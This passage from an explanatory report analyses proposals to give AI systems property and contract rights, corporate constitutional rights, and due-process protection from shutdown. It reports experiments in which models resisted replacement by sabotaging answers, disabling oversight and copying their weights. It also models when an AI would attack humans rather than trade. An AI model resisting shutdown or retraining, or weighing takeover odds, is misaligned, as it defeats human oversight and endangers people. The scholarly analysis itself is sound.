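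Zucca's main remedy for splitting is to add together the liabilities of companies under common control. Courts could apply that rule to A-corps fairly easily, because the public record would show which ones had the same owner. Applying it to ordinary American LLCs would be much harder, because their owners often do not appear on any public register.

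## Would property and contract rights for AI systems reduce conflict with humans?

Property and contract rights could make conflict less likely by giving AI systems something to lose, but probably only while those systems still need people. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, make a detailed case for these rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They accept that banning dangerous systems might be wiser, if feasible, and ask what the law should do if such systems appear anyway.

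### Why each side would strike first

The argument covers AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with humans' goals and can plan around what others are likely to do. The systems must also have "moderate power", meaning roughly human abilities, with a wide margin in both directions. Such a system has some chance of overpowering humans but can't count on it. The argument then has three steps:

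1. The owner will switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The law lets the owner delete the system, and the police would help if it resisted.
2. The system expects this. Whatever its goal is, it can't pursue that goal once it is off or retraining has changed the goal.
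3. Half-hearted resistance is dangerous. If the system harmed one executive to stay on, governments would come after it, so it does better to disable humans altogether. Humans can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first.

The second step has some experimental support. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The researchers staged these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would. Developers might train systems that do not resist shutdown, though Salib and Goldstein doubt that current training methods will work well on more capable systems.

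They model the argument as a game between AIs and humans. Each player can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy, meaning it yields more whatever the other player does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing only its own move. The two sides end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 if both had ignored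 each other. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a surprise attack yielded only 2,500, a side that expected the other to stay peaceful would do better to stay peaceful too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes the game a good test of a remedy, but rather weak evidence that war would happen by default.

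### Why punishment and a right to stay on are not enough

The threat of legal punishment would not deter an AI system from attacking people if the system already expects its owner to delete it, because it would have nothing more to lose.

A right not to be shut down would help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an owner could no longer delete a system freely but could still make it work on the owner's tasks all day. If the AIs obeyed, they would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to war, which would give them 1,000, and humans would prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would give humans 3,000.

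This peace is fragile. If the gain from attacking a side that doesn't fight back were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no concession by humans would secure it. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that gain to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and then the AIs would do better to attack.

The promise would also be hard to believe, because humans would have to give up whatever it gave the AIs and could later repeal it. Humans who expected AI systems to grow stronger would have a reason to attack while they could still win. Scholars of war call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

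### How trade changes the game

A treaty in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would fail because, if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If one side failed to deliver, the courts could still make it pay. The system would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who wrongly damaged it or its property.

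Property and contract rights would include much of the right not to be switched off, which would not reduce conflict by itself. In the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether AI companies could keep controlling their models as they do now. Salib said that they mostly could not, because a system cannot bargain if its maker can direct all its time or switch it off at will. He suggested that a system might owe its maker a share of its revenue, up to a cap, so that companies could still profit from building one.

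Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AI systems some rights that people have. A system with a right to improve itself or to reproduce could gain power very quickly, and one with a right to privacy could hide what it was doing. They take no firm position on political rights such as voting.

In one model of trade between humans and AI systems, each completed contract earns each side 3 points, while a surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 contracts each side has earned 5,001, so peace yields more than attacking if both sides expect trade to continue. This holds only if neither side knows which round will be the last. Otherwise, each side would plan to attack in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

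Two features of this game bias it towards peace. First, a payoff in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later payoffs would generally just mean more rounds were needed. But if each round counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Second, an attack earns 5,000 in total however late it comes, as if the attacker gave up all its earlier profits. A real attacker would probably keep them, and would compare the gain from attacking with the profits from future trade.

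A simpler calculation, which is not Salib and Goldstein's, makes that comparison. Suppose trade is worth 10 to an AI system in each period, and a gain one period later counts for 0.9 times as much. All its future trade is then worth:

$$10 + 9 + 8.1 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100$$

A takeover would be worth 150 to the system if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

| Chance of success | Expected value of attacking | Value of trading | What pays better |
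|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 75 | 100 | Trade |
| 80 per cent | 120 | 100 | Attack |

The system gains more from attacking than from trading if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Distrust lowers that threshold. If the system believes there is a 10 per cent chance in each period that humans will cancel its rights, each later period counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before. Its future trade is then worth about 53, and attacking is the better choice even at a 50 per cent chance of success.

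Even with trade, war remains a second equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to be caught off guard. They would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. Humans would then show that they meant to keep the peace by paying for work they could have taken by force. Salib and Goldstein see little danger in acting too soon, since people would probably unite to take the rights away if an AI system did something frightening. But AI systems could predict this too, which would give them a reason to doubt that the rights would last.

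Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern groups of people with similar abilities, and even then trade doesn't always prevent war, as Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

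### Would humans still be worth trading with?

AI systems will keep trading with people only if people have something to offer. The main reason to think they will is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so hiring one saves the lawyer $200. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, because directing a robot would use chips it needs for more valuable work.

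Whether these rights would reduce conflict depends on which resource the AI system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips could trade energy or medicine for them. But people do need energy, so a system short of it would have a reason to take the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

Filan raised two further problems in the interview. Comparative advantage means people can earn something, but not necessarily enough to live on. It might also take a very capable system more effort to explain a task to a person than to do it. Salib agreed that both could happen.

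Horses are a discouraging precedent. They could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because most were no longer worth what they cost to keep. Unlike horses, people own land, mines and companies, which they could sell or rent to AI systems. Sales would keep the peace only until the systems had bought what they wanted, while renting could keep it for longer if the systems continued to pay.

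### Could trade make AI systems strong enough to attack?

Some opponents of AI rights warn that such rights would disempower humans, because AI systems could use their earnings to gain power. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but only if a system of moderate power became so strong that it had little to fear from war and little to gain from trade. They expect few systems to reach that point, because even a strong system would usually find war wasteful. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect to get 40 per cent. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40 per cent.

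Under this proposal, the rights would also come with duties. An AI system would have to accept human oversight of any improvements to itself, stay out of weapons and political influence, and tell regulators how it used its computing power. Fines could deter it because it would have money to lose. Humans could meanwhile make war more damaging for AI systems, for example by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

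Salib and Goldstein argue that, at worst, rights would delay a war that would have happened anyway. This follows only if war is almost certain without rights, which is the weakest part of their argument. If humans could control AI systems for decades without granting them any rights, then rights would create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein also admit that a delayed war could be worse, because humans might have had some chance of winning the earlier one.

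Filan asked Salib what would happen if everyone could foresee that AI systems will one day stop needing people. Humans would want to attack before that day, the systems would want to attack before the humans did, and so on back to the present. The Thucydides Trap would then threaten contract rights as well as the right to stay on. Salib agreed that a foreseeable end to trade would lead to war now, and said people should be "medium worried" about such dangers. He hoped the date would remain uncertain, and that trade in the meantime would give both sides time to agree on limits, such as slower improvement of AI systems. That is reasonable, but it makes peace depend partly on the date staying hard to predict.

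Salib and Goldstein do not claim that rights would restrain "high-power" systems, which could defeat humanity at little risk to themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes giving even a superintelligent system permanent ownership of its weights and the computers it needs to exist, arguing in part that such systems would value a legal order that protected them from each other. They might well, but the legal order they set up could protect only AI systems.

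### Which copy holds the rights?

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, arguing that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate. A court enforcing a contract would need to identify the parties more exactly. Suppose an AI system signs a contract to design a vaccine, makes a thousand copies of itself and then deletes the original. The court would have to decide which copy owes the buyer the vaccine and which owns the payment.

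*How to Count AIs*, by the same two scholars and Yonathan Arbel, proposes assigning both the debt and the payment to an A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI systems. The systems in charge would have a reason to keep control away from any copy with different goals, because that copy might spend the company's money on something else. A-corps that chose their managers badly would tend to run out of money and computing power. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave more like single agents with stable goals.

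Holding property through an A-corp, a company run by AI systems, makes the property easier to trace but weakens the argument that property rights reduce conflict. If the A-corp's human owners can take its profits or replace its managers, the AI systems running it have less to lose from a war. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* also questions whether a company's rights are enough to secure cooperation when an AI system's existence is at stake, since a state can dissolve the company.

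Treating each side as one player also hides disagreements within it. One AI company could delete a system that most people wanted to leave alone, and one AI system with little to lose could attack while thousands of others continued to trade.

### Would the courts survive?

A contract is useful to an AI system only if human courts will enforce it against humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants already rely on courts in countries where they have few or no political rights. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

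Their footnotes contain a counterexample. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets, even though this badly damaged Portugal's trade. People who seize property can gain even when their country loses, so a rich AI system with no vote and few allies might be a tempting target.

Courts also have to be able to enforce their judgments against AI systems. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on contracts being small enough that a breach does not threaten the legal system. A court can easily order an AI system to refund one customer, but it may hesitate to seize the assets of a system that supplies all of a city's electricity. The protection courts offer could therefore shrink as AI-run businesses grow.

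### The ownerless plant operator

The ownerless company that operates the power plant already has most of the rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend for AI systems, because it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The AI system has no rights of its own, but it controls a company that has them. It has good reasons to avoid conflict with people, since it needs them to supply fuel, make spare parts and repair the turbines.

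Electricity could cause conflict because the city and the system's data centre both need it. As long as the system is short of chips or cash, it gains by selling power to the city. If it became short of power, every sale would leave less for its own computers.

A more immediate danger is that the company may not last. A company without an owner will normally have to dissolve, and an executor or a receiver could then gain the legal right to replace the AI system. The system would then be in the same position as one whose owner is about to switch it off. In the simplified example, three more periods of trade are worth 27.1, compared with 100 for trade that continues indefinitely. If success were also worth 150, refusing to hand over the plant would be the better choice once the chance of success exceeded about 18 per cent.

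A single plant at a known address, with limited fuel, would probably have a worse chance than that. Salib and Goldstein would then class the system as low-power, and they expect rights to make little difference to such systems. The odds would change if the same AI system ran a thousand plants and its copies could coordinate. A court order against one plant could then look like a threat to all of them.

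## What could an AI-run company claim under a constitution?

In the United States, an AI-run company could probably claim most of the constitutional rights that other companies have, because those rights belong to the company and don't normally depend on who manages it. They are rights against the government, such as the right to a fair hearing before officials close a factory.

However, judges have often justified these rights by pointing to the people behind the company. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the philosopher Christian List in calling corporate rights derivative, unlike the rights that humans have for their own sake. If a company has rights for the sake of its owners and staff, it might lose some of its rights when an AI system replaces those people.

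The Supreme Court came close to saying so in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the religious owners of a craft-shop chain objected to paying for some kinds of contraception for their employees. The Court wrote that companies, apart from the humans who own, run and work for them, "cannot do anything at all". The ownerless plant operator would be a counterexample. Alexander and colleagues cite the case as giving privately held companies a right to religious freedom, but that right came from a federal statute, not the Constitution.

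### Property

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the city took over the power station to run it as a public utility, it would owe the plant operator roughly what a willing buyer would pay for it. But a government usually owes nothing for stopping a harmful activity. When Kansas banned alcohol production, a brewery lost most of its value, and in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court refused to order compensation.

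In an 1882 railway tax case, Justice Stephen Field reasoned that courts should look through a company to the people who compose it and protect their property. That reasoning doesn't fit a company with no shareholders, but a court would probably still order the city to pay for the station, because the company's creditors would lose money if the city could take it for nothing. If the company later dissolved, whatever remained after its debts might go to the state as unclaimed property, which would return some of the city's payment to the public.

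### A fair hearing

The government must also follow due process before it takes anyone's property. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) divides due process into two parts. Substantive due process protects a few fundamental freedoms, such as marrying, even when the government follows a fair procedure. Doing business is not one of them, so an economic rule needs only a rational basis, meaning a plausible link to a legitimate aim. Procedural due process requires officials to take steps such as giving notice and hearing the other side. An AI-run company could therefore rarely get a safety law struck down, but it could insist that officials apply the law fairly.

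Courts decide how much procedure is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. The risk of a mistake applies just as well to a company without people, because an inspector can misread a pressure gauge at its plant as easily as at any other.

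### Searches and silence

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that companies have some protection from unreasonable searches, because a company is an association of individuals. Since *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), safety inspectors have generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace without the company's consent. A few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, are exceptions.

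Protection against searches is rather thin for a power station. In 1978 Dow Chemical refused federal inspectors a second visit to two power stations at its Michigan plant, so the inspectors hired a photographer to take pictures of the plant from the air. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the aerial photography was not a search. A factory where nobody works has trade secrets but little personal privacy, so a court might give the ownerless plant operator even less protection.

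*Hale* also established that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to be forced to give evidence against oneself. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the only shareholder of two companies had to hand over their records even though the records might incriminate him. A human executive can still refuse to testify about what she knew. An AI manager has no such right, and the logs of its reasoning belong to the company. Prosecutors could therefore demand those logs, which are much closer to a manager's private thoughts than what they can get from a company run by people.

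### Voting and political spending

Companies have no constitutional right to vote, but a few towns in Delaware let companies that own property vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies. Newark later changed its rules. Where such rules remain, an AI system that could form companies cheaply and buy each a small plot of land could do the same on a larger scale.

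Companies have a right to spend money on political speech. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from campaigning in most referendums. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this right to elections for office. Companies can spend as much as they like on advertisements if they act independently of the candidates, but they cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office.

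The Court's two main reasons were that a company is an association of citizens, who keep their right to speak when they organise this way, and that voters have an interest in hearing arguments whoever makes them. The first reason does not apply to a company with no humans in it, but the second might.

### Speech that no human chose

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment protects moderation decisions left to AI. She agreed that its free speech protections cover a platform's editorial choices. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she wrote, their choice is protected even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and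 tell it to remove whatever is hateful (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog), because it is unclear whether any human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice.

Her opinion does not bind other courts, but Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and two others, had similar doubts, as reflected in The Volokh Conspiracy's headline, *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. The owners in Barrett's example at least told the tool what to look for, whereas no living person would have given the ownerless plant operator even that instruction.

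In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide described earlier, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida relied on Barrett's opinion. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had written. Conway replied that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots.) She said she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage of the case. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

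Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026) argues that courts should start with the users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), Americans won the right to receive foreign communist propaganda without asking the post office for it, though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no rights of their own. The same argument would protect people who want to read a chatbot's answers. In 1983, an appeals court refused to consider the free speech rights of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners charged passers-by to hear him, because he was not a person. That ruling is no obstacle to the argument, since the court did not decide whether Blackie's audience had a right to hear him.

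A right for listeners could easily protect too much, since almost any rule about a chatbot affects what someone reads. Dobson Santiago would therefore not extend First Amendment protection to a product's functional design, such as a lack of age checks. He concedes that this distinction is hard to apply when the alleged defect is what the chatbot tells a lonely teenager.

Courts have not settled the matter since. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in 2026 a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law restricting algorithmic feeds for children. The judge held that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August ruling from San Jose for protecting a platform's decision to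 block speech but not its decision to recommend it. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, but that case was still at an early stage in July, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*

### The plant operator funds a campaign

Suppose the city holds a referendum on buying the power station, and the plant operator spends $5 million on advertisements against the purchase. If the supervised version's board approves the campaign, *Bellotti* clearly protects the advertisements. They would probably still be protected if the board left the details to the AI system, because humans would have chosen the message.

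The ownerless version would have to rely on the voters' interest in hearing its case. That is a serious argument, but such interests do not always prevail. In *Bluman v. FEC*, a federal court upheld a ban on election spending by foreigners living temporarily in the United States, because they were not part of the country's political community. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without giving reasons. A legislature could argue that AI systems are also outside that community. But *Bluman* concerned elections for office, and a ban would be harder to defend in a referendum on the plant operator's own property.

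A narrower law could follow the election rules for foreign nationals, who may not take part in an American company's decisions about election spending, even if the company itself may spend. A similar rule for AI systems would let the supervised plant operator campaign once its board agreed, but would stop the ownerless version from campaigning. Requiring disclosure that an AI system ordered an advertisement would be legally safer still, since eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules.

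### Dissolving a company and pausing a person

A right to speak gives a company little protection if the state can dissolve it. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the state can dissolve companies because it creates them through registration. The state does not create human beings, so someone refused a birth certificate may be unable to exercise her rights but is still a person.

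On this view, dissolving an AI-run company is already a way to shut it down, but someone still has to stop the program that runs the turbines afterward.

Alexander and Simon are more interested in the possibility that a state could one day recognise an AI system as a natural person. The state bans on AI personhood are meant to prevent this. The criteria they suggest for this recognition include reasoning, a lasting identity, the ability to keep promises and perhaps consciousness. They assume that such a system would have a right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life.

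They argue that an off-switch would still be lawful if it only paused the system. Deleting the system would be like an execution. A pause that saved its weights and current state would restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's, and would cost it less, since it would not age or suffer while it was off. Due process would then work roughly as follows:

1. A trusted monitoring system, which is not itself a person, detects signs of danger and pauses the AI system at once.
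2. A board of humans and AI persons holds a hearing, at which a representative whom the system chose in advance argues its case.
3. The board either restarts the system or keeps it paused, and its decision is open to appeal.
4. The board reviews the pause at regular intervals, and the government may have to show each time why it should continue.

Alexander and Simon think such guarantees could also make AI systems less likely to resist, because they would lose less by being switched off. That is plausible for a short pause, but Alexander and Simon would also let courts order retraining, as courts now order psychiatric treatment. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to resist retraining just as they would resist deletion, and a promise to save a system's weights would not change that. Alexander and Simon accept that courts would have to examine any retraining very closely.

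The scheme might also exclude the most dangerous systems. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI system that cannot reliably act morally would probably not count as a natural person. Such a system would have no right to a hearing and so, by their own reasoning, more cause to resist.

### The plant operator contests a closure order

Suppose inspectors find gas leaking at the plant operator's factory and order the factory to close that afternoon. The company is entitled to a hearing, but not necessarily before the closure. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut dangerous mines immediately, because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. At the hearing, the plant operator could show, for example, that a sensor had failed. If the danger was real, it would probably not get compensation for lost business.

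The ownerless company would have the same right, but its AI system might not keep control of the case. The company would need to hire a lawyer, and the inspectors could ask who had authorised her to act. The court might then appoint a receiver, who could accept the closure on the company's behalf and replace the AI system. Because the AI system is property, it could not object in its own name.

A company that defied a court order would be in a worse position. Someone who disobeys a court order usually cannot escape punishment by arguing afterwards that the order was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied this rule to Martin Luther King and other civil rights marchers in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). It would be unlikely to make an exception for a power station, so the company would have to obey the order first and appeal later.

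### Handing public decisions to a machine

A company has no constitutional right to exercise public power. American courts have occasionally struck down laws that gave private bodies such power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the whole industry, including companies that disagreed. The Court objected especially to giving businesses power over their competitors.

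Private bodies may still advise the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much money is needed, because a government agency makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, the city could ask the plant operator's AI system which districts should lose electricity during a shortage, as long as an official could reject its answer. This rule is easy to satisfy on paper, but an official who has ten minutes to decide and no other advice will nearly always approve the recommendation.

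Albania went further, at least in name, when Prime Minister Edi Rama put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet as minister for public procurement in September 2025, as bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for it. When he gave Diella the floor in parliament, its speech included a complaint that people had called it unconstitutional, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

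Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two decrees. They argued that the government had created a new kind of ministry and assigned powers without a basis in the constitution or the law. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court held that the decrees did not lay down general rules that it could review, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government. It also said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

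The court published its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a program that processes procurement data and has no rights of its own. It found that Diella was legally neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

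The government kept Diella, its AI minister, only because the court decided that Diella was not actually a minister. The ruling makes clear that Rama is answerable for Diella's mistakes, but it does not guarantee that anyone checks Diella's work. A company that loses a contract will care more about whether anyone does than about Diella's title. Tirana Times reported that an actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella has brought a separate case to have it suspended.

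### When a company runs a town

A company can also gain something like public power without a government handing it over. A shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, including its streets and pavements. When Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to stop handing out religious literature there, a deputy sheriff arrested her for trespassing. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, holding that the company could not use its ownership to silence her because it had opened the town to the public and ran it like any other.

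Later courts have kept the *Marsh* rule narrow. *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) is much closer to the plant operator's situation. A Pennsylvania electricity company cut off a customer, Catherine Jackson, for not paying her bills. She argued that it owed her notice and a hearing, as a government would. The Supreme Court disagreed because supplying electricity was not traditionally a job that only governments did. It ruled this way even though the state regulated the company heavily and Jackson had no other supplier.

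The plant operator could therefore demand a fair hearing before the city closed it permanently, but the constitution would not require it to give customers a hearing before cutting off their electricity. Ordinary utility laws would protect many customers, though legislators can change those laws. *Marsh* would apply only if the operator also came to own the streets and police them.

### Germany and the European Union

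Whether there are people behind a company matters more directly in German law. Article 19(3) of the German constitution extends basic rights to domestic juristic persons as far as the nature of each right allows. The Federal Constitutional Court has traditionally explained this as a way to protect the freedom of the people who form and use such bodies. An ownerless company would fit that explanation badly. But German foundations also have basic rights, despite having no owners or members. They do have human founders and managers, so a court could decide the plant operator's case either way.

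German companies can win compensation for government-ordered closures. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the country's nuclear phase-out but ruled that some power companies should receive compensation for certain losses. It also heard a complaint from a subsidiary of Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, although state-owned companies normally cannot claim basic rights in Germany. The court made this exception mainly because of EU law on the freedom to do business in other member states.

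EU law also gives companies a limited right to silence. Since *Orkem* (1989), a company under investigation for breaking competition law has not had to answer questions that would force it to admit guilt. It still has to hand over existing documents, which would probably include an AI manager's logs.

German courts can be more demanding about what private companies owe the public. In 2018 the Constitutional Court upheld a football club's nationwide stadium ban on a fan, but said that a company that controls access to an important part of social life cannot exclude people arbitrarily and should normally hear them first. Catherine Jackson and the plant operator's customers would have had a better argument there.

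## How does control of industry become power over a government?

Officials may change their plans because of what an AI system that runs a power station might do, even though the system has no vote and holds no public office. Ordinary companies have had this kind of influence for centuries. It works in at least five ways.

| Route | Why officials give way | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
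| Essential supplies | Closing the plant would cut off electricity | No |
| Investment | They want jobs and growth before the next election | No |
| Tax revenue | The public budget relies on the company | No |
| Lobbying | The company offers money, information or help | Yes |
| Private force | They fear violence or sabotage | Yes |

Intent here means choosing an act because of its likely effect on officials, which doesn't require humanlike beliefs. A company can also use the first three routes on purpose, by making threats, but they can work without intent. For example, a mayor may cancel a safety inspection of the plant operator because she fears a blackout, and the AI system may never learn that she had planned the inspection.

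### What it costs to close the plant

Suppose that closing the plant operator would cost its region $20 million a day in lost production and emergency measures, and that a replacement would take 180 days. The region would lose:

$$\$20 \text{ million} \times 180 = \$3.6 \text{ billion}$$

The government faces this cost before it acts, and the figure doesn't include the price of the new power station. If the company's misconduct costs the public $500 million, closing the plant costs about seven times as much as tolerating the misconduct.

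Spare capacity changes the sum. If $L$ is the daily loss, $T$ is the number of days and $s$ is the share of the loss that other suppliers can prevent, the cost is:

$$L \times (1 - s) \times T$$

| Spare capacity | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million × 180 | $3.6 billion |
| Prevents 60 per cent of the loss at once | $8 million × 180 | $1.44 billion |
| Prevents 60 per cent, but only after 30 days | $20 million × 30 + $8 million × 150 | $1.8 billion |
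| Prevents 60 per cent at once, and the replacement takes 60 days | $8 million × 60 | $480 million |

A reserve that replaces half the electricity may prevent much more than half the loss, because grid managers can keep hospitals and water pumps running and cut off less valuable uses first. But a reserve that runs on the same AI system would be little help in a dispute with that system.

Suppose the reserve in the second row costs $100 million a year. It saves $2.16 billion if the plant closes, so it pays for itself if the chance of a closure is above about 5 per cent a year. It would also help in ordinary breakdowns, and officials who have it can refuse demands that they would otherwise accept. If the company demanded a tax exemption worth $200 million a year, for example, granting it for 18 years would cost as much as one closure.

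The $3.6 billion covers only the government's side of the dispute. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) describes business and the state as depending on each other. The plant operator would lose its customers, and without sales it would eventually be unable to pay for fuel. It might still hold out longer than a company run by people, because it has no wages to pay and could cut its own computing to a minimum.

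Governments already depend on private suppliers in this way. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with sea drones. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink and had no comparable substitute. An essay in American Affairs argues that depending on a firm's products in this way can bias public decisions even if the firm never lobbies.

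### Investment

The classic account of the second route is *Politics and Markets* (1977) by Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale. In a market economy, companies decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to produce. Officials can forbid many things, but they can't easily order a company to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. *The Structural Power of Business* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) explains that, in his view, a democratic government persuades companies to give up some of their veto power in return for favourable policies, infrastructure and legitimacy.

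Control of industry can give power over a government without anyone making a threat. Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that markets punish governments automatically. If a new tax makes a factory unprofitable, the owner closes it to stop losing money, and voters blame the government for the lost jobs. An AI system that ran factories only for profit would have the same effect.

*Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla began building in 2020 with provisional permits and had nearly finished when the state gave its final approval in March 2022. By then a refusal would have meant tearing down a factory that was supposed to employ about 12,000 people.

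Critics such as the political scientist David Vogel objected that Lindblom's account doesn't explain well why businesses lose many political fights. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, try to explain these losses by dividing business influence into separate links. A company has power over its workers because it can dismiss them, and workers have power over the government because they can vote it out. The company loses influence if either link weakens, or if officials stop believing that it would carry out its threat to dismiss workers.

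Babic and colleagues use the example of a Dutch tax on dividends. Shell, Unilever and two other multinationals had lobbied for years to abolish it. In October 2017 Mark Rutte's new coalition agreed, although the change would cost almost €2 billion and most of the public opposed it. Ministers hoped it would help bring Unilever's headquarters to the Netherlands. A year later, Unilever abandoned the move after protests from British shareholders, and within two weeks the government dropped its plan to abolish the tax. Babic and colleagues treat this as a defeat for big business. But the danger that companies would leave was real, since Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022.

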